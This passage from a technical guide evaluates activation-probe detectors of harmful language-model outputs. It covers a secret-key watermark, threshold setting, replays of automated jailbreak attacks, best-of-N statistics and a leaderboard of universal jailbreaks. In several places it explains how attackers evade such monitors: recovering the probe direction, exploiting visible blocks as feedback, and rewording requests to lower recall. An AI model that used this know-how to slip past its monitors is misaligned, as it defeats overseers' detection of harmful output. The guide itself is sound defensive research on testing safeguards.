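3. As the deployed model writes an answer, the detector measures how closely each token's activation points toward w. It averages the results, with later tokens counting more, and flags the answer if the average is above the threshold.

The measure of direction is the cosine c = h·w / (‖h‖ ‖w‖). For token t, the training losses are

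harmful answer: KL_t − λ r_t c_t

harmless answer: KL_t + λ r_t c_t

The KL term again keeps the model close to the original, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight r_t rises from 0 to 1 over the part of the answer used for training. For harmful answers, that part starts at the first harmful token, so training doesn't mark a harmless opening sentence as harmful.

An attacker who picks another key gets a direction almost unrelated to the real one, because random directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles. The method assumes that the attacker knows the original model, the training procedure and how the provider draws keys, and can send the deployed model any number of requests. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the key, can't see the deployed model's activations and never learns which answers the detector flags.

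The last two conditions matter as much as keeping the key secret. Someone with the deployed model's weights could probably recover much of the secret direction by training an ordinary probe on its activations, because the fine-tuning made that direction separate harmful answers from harmless ones. A service that visibly blocks flagged answers would also give attackers feedback. The method therefore suits silent monitoring on a private server better than visible blocking or a published model.

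### Results against attackers without the key

Aremu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the adaptive test, the attacker prepared attacks against a substitute detector, then used them on the real one. For the watermark, the substitute had a different key. The other test used the same kind of attack without a substitute detector.

| Detector | Harmful answers missed, no substitute | Harmful answers missed, with substitute |
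|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the last column, in which the watermark missed less than half as many harmful answers as the next-best detector. But attackers who know about the defence can still use the attack that doesn't account for it, which got past the watermark 68% of the time. If attackers use whichever attack works better against each detector, the miss rates are 68% for the watermark and 88% to 93% for the others. The watermark still performs best, but its lead is much smaller than in the adaptive test. This comparison is approximate because the two columns come from separate tests.

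Attacking several substitute detectors at once didn't seem to help. Of 1,000 candidate attacks, only 16 got past four detectors with different keys, and 6 of those 16 (37.5%) also got past a fifth. That rate is almost the same as for attacks prepared against one key, although 16 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The team suspects that some harmful answers produce a weak watermark under any key, and changing the key wouldn't help with those.

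A detector used for silent monitoring can be useful even with a high miss rate if the attacker needs many harmful answers. If misses are independent, an attacker who wants five answers has a 0.7% chance of avoiding every flag at a miss rate of 37%, and a 15% chance at 68%. The chance would be higher if one successful attack could be reused for all five.

The comparison with the ordinary probe doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the direction secret, because the team trained both detectors on the same data but fine-tuned the language model only for the watermark. The watermark missed fewer harmful answers in three of four tests without an adaptive attacker, so some of its advantage may come from the fine-tuning making harmful answers easier to detect. A test with the same fine-tuning and a published direction would separate the two effects.

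Performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly. Across seven benchmarks, the change ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.2 points in writing code. Checking an answer takes almost no extra computation, and fine-tuning took about four hours on one GPU.

A provider can also give each rule its own secret direction to identify which rule an answer broke. In a test with 20 invented people whose private details the model had memorised, the system identified the right person in 80% of disclosures, compared with 5% for guessing. Overlapping kinds of harm, such as fraud and identity theft, might be harder to tell apart.

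### What happens if the key leaks

Anyone who obtains the key can copy the detector's secret direction exactly and search for weaknesses offline, so the watermark loses the protection of secrecy. The paper reports a 100% miss rate when the attacker's key matches the real one, but the team kept only attacks that had already got past a detector with that key. This selection guaranteed the 100% rate, so the figure doesn't show how much work such an attack takes.

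Replacing a leaked key is harder than changing a password because the model has learned to express the key. The provider has to fine-tune the model again with a new key, set a new threshold and repeat the safety tests. That is quick for a model with 7 billion parameters but could take much longer for a large commercial one. Some of the attacks prepared with the old key would also still work, since attacks made for one key got past another 37% of the time on average.

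### Choosing between the four methods

| Method | Access the developer needs | Cost | Effect on ordinary use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the detector on its failures | Activations and examples of missed attacks | Low for each round, apart from finding the failures | Answers stay the same, but false alarms may rise | Moderate gains for a text detector; a white-box attacker still succeeded after 70 rounds |
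| Train the model to keep harm visible | Permission to change the model's weights | High, because training includes repeated attacks | Could change answers; little evidence on how much | Attacks took more work but still succeeded; the detailed case study covers two small models |
| Train the model against a probe's score | Permission to change the model's weights | Moderate, with a new or updated probe after every step | Fewer harmful answers, but some evasive or garbled ones | Good evidence of changed behaviour in two models; no attacks aimed at the probe |
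| Add a secret watermark | Permission to change the weights, and a key that stays secret | Moderate to set up, very low for each answer | Up to 2.2 points lower on benchmarks | Fewer misses in one study when the attacker lacked the key; no test with access to the detector |

Retraining the detector is the best place to start, because it is easy to undo and doesn't affect the model's answers. It is also the only one of the four options available to a company that can read a model's activations but not change its weights. For a provider that runs its own model and reviews flags silently, watermarking has the most direct evidence of working against attackers who know the method, but it misses too much harmful content to replace other safeguards.

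After changing the language model, the developer also has to retrain and retest the other probes that use its activations. It is sensible to keep some attacks and at least one probe design out of training entirely, as an independent test.

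## Testing robustness and interpreting the results

A probe can do very well on public benchmarks before anyone has attacked it. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (September 2026), Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi trained a small neural network on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B to recognise harmful prompts. They report F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0.

The paper is mainly concerned with outside attackers who disguise their requests. WildJailbreak contains many such requests, but Khatri and colleagues tested only its plain ones and left adversarial robustness to future work. They also argue that an outsider can't easily counter a probe without access to the activations it reads. But an attacker can change the activations without seeing them, because every rewording changes them. In Karne's tests, making requests less direct was enough to cut a probe's recall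 from 94% to 43%.

F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On BeaverTails, the probe had a precision of 84.1%, a recall of 81.4% and an F1 of 82.7%. Precision depends heavily on how common harmful cases are in the test. If half of the test cases were harmful, the probe must have flagged about 15% of the harmless ones. On a service with 1,000 harmful exchanges among 10 million a day, it would then catch 814 of them and raise about 1.5 million false alarms. F1 would fall from 83% to 0.1% with the same probe and threshold. With the 99% result on WildJailbreak, the same calculation gives about 30,000 false alarms a day, and only 3% of the flags would be correct.

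An F1 score doesn't show how a probe would perform on real traffic. If the test includes no attacks, the score also provides no evidence of robustness.

### Six steps, in order

A developer should fix the threshold before testing and keep it for every test. Otherwise, a probe can appear to resist attacks only because someone has lowered its threshold.

| Step | False conclusion if the developer skips it |
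|---|---|
| 1. Set the threshold on harmless data kept out of training and the final test | The false-positive rate in use will be as low as the rate in the test |
| 2. Test ordinary harmful cases | The probe misses attacks because they are clever, when it also misses plain requests |
| 3. Replay recorded attacks | High recall on plain requests carries over to disguised ones |
| 4. Commission adaptive attacks | A probe that catches old attacks will stop someone who is trying to get past it |
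| 5. Check whether each unflagged answer is harmful | Every attack the probe misses gives the attacker something useful |
| 6. Report recall at the false-positive rate used in deployment, with intervals | A good result is reliable, when it came from a loose threshold or a small sample |

### Thresholds and ordinary cases: the Iris Cyber Probe

Reflection AI's recurrent probe from the earlier sections, published in November 2026 as the Iris Cyber Probe, is a useful example because its tests cover most of these steps. Alfano and colleagues built it to detect cyber misuse of Beam, the company's model with 501 billion parameters. The probe reads the activations entering one layer. A small network condenses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64, and a recurrent unit then updates a memory u of 128 numbers at every token:

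u_t = (1 − g_t) u_(t−1) + g_t c_t

The new content c_t and the gate g_t, which is between 0 and 1, both come from the current token. An exponential average has the same form but a fixed gate, whereas this probe learns when to update. If g_t is close to 0, the memory barely changes, so the probe can carry evidence of harm past many unimportant tokens. The probe has about 350,000 weights, and the team trained it on more than a million labelled passages.

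The team used 3,846 harmless sessions to choose two sets of thresholds, one to flag at most 1% of the sessions and the other at most 5%. They kept these thresholds for every other test. The table shows the percentage of harmless cases that the probe flagged.

| Harmless traffic | 1% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| All new test sessions | 0.98 | 5.44 |
| Test sessions from real deployments | 1.32 | 6.93 |
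| Test sessions from the security company Gray Swan | 1.75 | 19.30 |
| Single questions about cybersecurity | 2.00 | 5.73 |
| Public coding sessions | 0.09 | 0.56 |

On new sessions from the same mix of sources, the false-positive rates were close to their targets. On other traffic, the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate produced rates from 0.56% to 19.30%, although the highest figure is imprecise. A threshold gives the intended false-positive rate only on traffic similar to the data used to set it, so a company that sells mainly to security teams can't rely on a rate measured on ordinary coding traffic.

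The probe caught 93.1% of the 25,004 harmful passages in the test at the 5% setting and 65.0% at the 1% setting. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that judged the same passages as text, caught 72.7% at the 5% setting and 27.7% at the 1% setting. A developer who needs the stricter 1% setting should expect the probe to miss about a third of the harmful passages.

The 93.1% is a share of passages, whereas the 5% is a share of harmless sessions. The probe flagged 10.8% of the harmless passages in the test. Most of these false alarms were in sessions that also contained something harmful, where the probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless passages, compared with 0.80% in entirely harmless sessions. The higher rate matters mainly if the system is supposed to interrupt only the harmful part of a session. Some of the errors may be in the labels, because the team reviewed these flagged passages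 and thought that many did contain harm. The same automated process produced both the test and training labels, so the test can't reveal mistakes that the process makes consistently.

AUROC would hide much of this. On single cybersecurity requests, the Iris probe had a higher AUROC (0.962) than the three text classifiers it was compared with. But all three did better than the probe when Alfano and colleagues counted only false-positive rates below 10%.

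### Replaying recorded attacks

For the replay, the team used attacks by Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam's help with 88 harmful tasks, and Gray Swan's automated judge counted 1,282 of them as successful, or 8.27%. The team ran the successful exchanges through Beam again with the probe attached, at the 5% setting:

| Outcome | Attempts | Share of all attempts |
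|---|---|---|
| Successful without the probe | 1,282 | 8.27% |
| Flagged before the answer began | 1,171 | 7.55% |
| Flagged during the answer | 24 | 0.15% |
| Successful and never flagged | 87 | 0.56% |

The probe caught 93% of the successful attacks. Requests that the model refused aren't counted, so they don't inflate this figure. In 24 cases, the probe flagged the attack late. If the user had already received something useful before the flag in all 24, the remaining success rate would be 0.72%.

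The probe looks less effective when the team counts tasks instead of attempts. Before the probe, Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 tasks. With the probe, 16 tasks still had at least one success that it never flagged. The per-task count matters because an attacker needs only one unflagged success to get help with a task.

Shade adapted its attacks only to Beam and its existing safeguards. It got no feedback from the probe, so the test was a static replay, and Shade had no basis for choosing wording that lowered the probe's score. With access to the probe's flags, it could have dropped the 1,195 flagged attacks and built on the other 87. The 0.56% estimate is therefore probably too low for an attacker who can see the flags.

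### Commissioning adaptive attacks

In an adaptive test, the attackers should get at least the feedback real users would get. If the service will visibly block flagged answers, the attackers need to see the blocks, as participants did in the paid red-teaming of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. If the developer plans to publish the model and the probe, the attackers need the weights as well.

The result also depends on how strong the attacker is. Alfano and colleagues compared two automated attackers on the same 100 harmful objectives, with Beam's defences held fixed. Within 256 queries per objective, the stronger attacker succeeded on 84% of the objectives and the weaker one on 54%. The stronger attacker reached 50% within 30 queries, while the weaker one needed 131. A developer who tested with only the weaker attacker would have thought Beam much safer than it was. Search effort can matter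 just as much. In Fujitsu's white-box test, a short search was far less effective than a longer one.

The developer should report who attacked the system, what they could see, how many attempts they made and how much time they had. It also helps to have the same attackers try the system with the probe switched off, because a low success rate could come from the model's own refusals rather than the probe. Once the developer has retrained the probe on the successful attacks, testing the next version requires new ones.

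### How the number of tries changes the result

Because attackers can try again, they may eventually succeed even when the attack success rate is only 0.56%. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200, or about 67%.

In the replay, the probe's failures were concentrated on a few tasks, so real tries can't be treated as independent draws at the average rate. Shade made about 176 tries per task. If each had had a 0.56% chance of an unflagged success, about 55 of the 88 tasks would have had at least one, but only 16 did. If Shade spread its tries evenly, the chance of an unflagged success on those 16 tasks averaged about 3% per try, and an attacker would have needed around 32 tries for a first success. The other 72 tasks had no unflagged successes after about 176 tries each.

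Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation mathematically. They assume that each request has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two values, α and β. When N is large, the share of requests with at least one success is approximately

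1 − C N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the share grows slowly as attackers keep trying.

The table compares this model with independent tries at the average rate. It uses the exact version of the formula with α = 0.075 and β = 13.3, which reproduce both the 0.56% average and the 18% of tasks with an unflagged success after 176 tries. The last column is only an illustration, because a proper estimate would need the results for each task.

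| Tries per task | Tasks with a success, same chance for every task | Tasks with a success, chance varies by task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| 200 | 67% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 28% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 39% |

Both columns start from the same success rate per try, so a developer can't use that rate alone to predict how often a persistent attacker would succeed, or to rank attacks reliably. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack method that did worse than another on a single try had overtaken it by 15 tries. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract and 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. These tests covered jailbreaks of language models, not attacks on probes, and the fitted values apply only to the attack,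 model, judge and set of requests tested.

The model also assumes that a given request has the same chance of success on every attempt, so it leaves out attackers who learn from failures or reuse a working attack. Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers red-teaming by 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages to AI models. The overall success rate was 2.8% per attempt, but only 1,179 of the participants ever succeeded.

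A robustness report should give the success rate per try, the share of harmful tasks with at least one unflagged success, and the number of tries per task. In the Iris replay, 16 of 88 tasks had at least one unflagged success after about 176 tries each.

### Checking the answers that got through

Researchers usually use another language model to decide which attacks succeeded. The detector looks better than it is if this judge misses harmful answers, and worse if the judge counts vague or useless answers as harmful.

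FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research group, tested the automated judge it used in a public comparison of AI systems. Members of its red team labelled 600 responses to attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The judge's verdicts matched their labels on 89.0% of the responses. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

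A developer who knows these two error rates can correct an observed success rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate)

Correcting with FAR.AI's figures raises an observed success rate of 50% to about 64%, because the judge missed many real successes. It lowers an observed rate of 5% to about 3.6%, because the judge's false alarms matter more at low rates. Below 2.3%, the corrected rate is negative, so false alarms alone could account for every apparent success. An automated judge is therefore least reliable for the strongest defences. But a strong defence also leaves few answers to check, and people could have read all 87 unflagged successes in the Iris replay. They would also have to sample the attacks that the judge counted as failures, since these could include harmful answers it had missed.

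Human labels have limits too. FAR.AI's labellers weren't weapons specialists. They checked whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess, but not whether it was correct, so a convincing but wrong set of instructions would count as a success.

### Intervals, and what zero means

A test may find no errors simply because it was too small. GLM-5.3 Flash, one of the text classifiers that Alfano and colleagues compared with their probe, flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. That doesn't mean that its false-positive rate is zero. The team used a standard formula, the Wilson interval, which gives this upper limit at 95% confidence when there are no events in n cases:

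upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For n = 3,217, the limit is 0.12%. On a service with 10 million similar sessions a day, a rate at that limit would produce about 12,000 false alarms a day. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 38,000 harmless sessions with no flags.

The Iris probe flagged 18 of the same sessions (0.56%) at the 5% setting. The same method gives an interval of 0.35% to 0.88%.

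Before calculating an interval, the developer has to decide what counts as a separate observation. The replay included 15,507 attempts, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide much less information than 15,507 independent attempts would. The team therefore resampled the 88 tasks, keeping all attempts at each task together. Sixteen of the 88 tasks had an unflagged success, and the Wilson interval for that share is 11.5% to 27.5%, wide enough that another probe with 20 such tasks wouldn't be clearly worse.

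Intervals like these account only for the uncertainty from which cases happened to be in the test. They don't account for variation between training runs, a poorly chosen threshold, traffic that differs from the test data, or new kinds of attack.

### Testing a whole deployed system

Outside researchers usually can't test a probe on its own, because they have access only to the finished service. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, shows how much they can still learn by attacking the whole service. Timm's team sent the same attacks to four companies' leading models through their public interfaces. They built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

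The team called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried every attack on eight requests per field. If an attack worked on at least half of those, they tested it on 24 more, and if it still worked at least half the time, they tested it on all 72.

| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
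|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These results cover everything between the attacker and the answer, including the model's training, any classifiers and the software that connects them, so they reveal large differences in protection that tests of separate components could miss. For example, a good classifier would not improve the result if someone had accidentally switched it off. The results also confirm how much the attacker matters. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones.

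The dollar figures are useful mainly for comparing systems. According to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a universal jailbreak for cyber requests cost $24 to find on Grok 4.5. The technical report gives a more detailed estimate of $206, which includes the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably. Both figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

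The zeros for the two strongest systems need the same caution as zero false alarms. Even if none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, up to about 0.3% of all such attacks could be. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 0.3% would be around 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The team also left out every method that adapts to the system under attack, because such methods cost much more to run. Timm and colleagues note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust systems. According to the launch post, a system without a universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

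The judge's misses further weaken the zeros as evidence. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes on every kind of request, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even a perfect attack would be expected to reach only 67%. The testing found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four systems. The judge's misses can't fully explain the zeros, because the same process found ten on the older Grok 4.3, but they may have hidden some.

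A system with no universal jailbreak can still give individual harmful answers. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt succeeds and has tested newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 2.9% of attempts to get help with biological weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon's failed in 6.2%. These rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts because the attacks and the definition of success differ.

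These results provide little information about a detector inside the system. When an attack fails, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused it, a text classifier blocked it or a probe flagged it, or even whether the system has a probe. The leaderboard also counts only harmful requests, so a system that refused every question would get a perfect result. Timm's team recommend activation monitors as one layer of defence, but they couldn't compare the same system with and without one, so the leaderboard provides no direct evidence for that advice.

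The developer can make this comparison by recording the probe's score, every other safeguard's decision and the answer the model would have given with the safeguards off. Suppose 1,000 attacks reach a system and none succeeds. If the model refused 990 of them by itself, the test measures only how the detectors handle the other ten.
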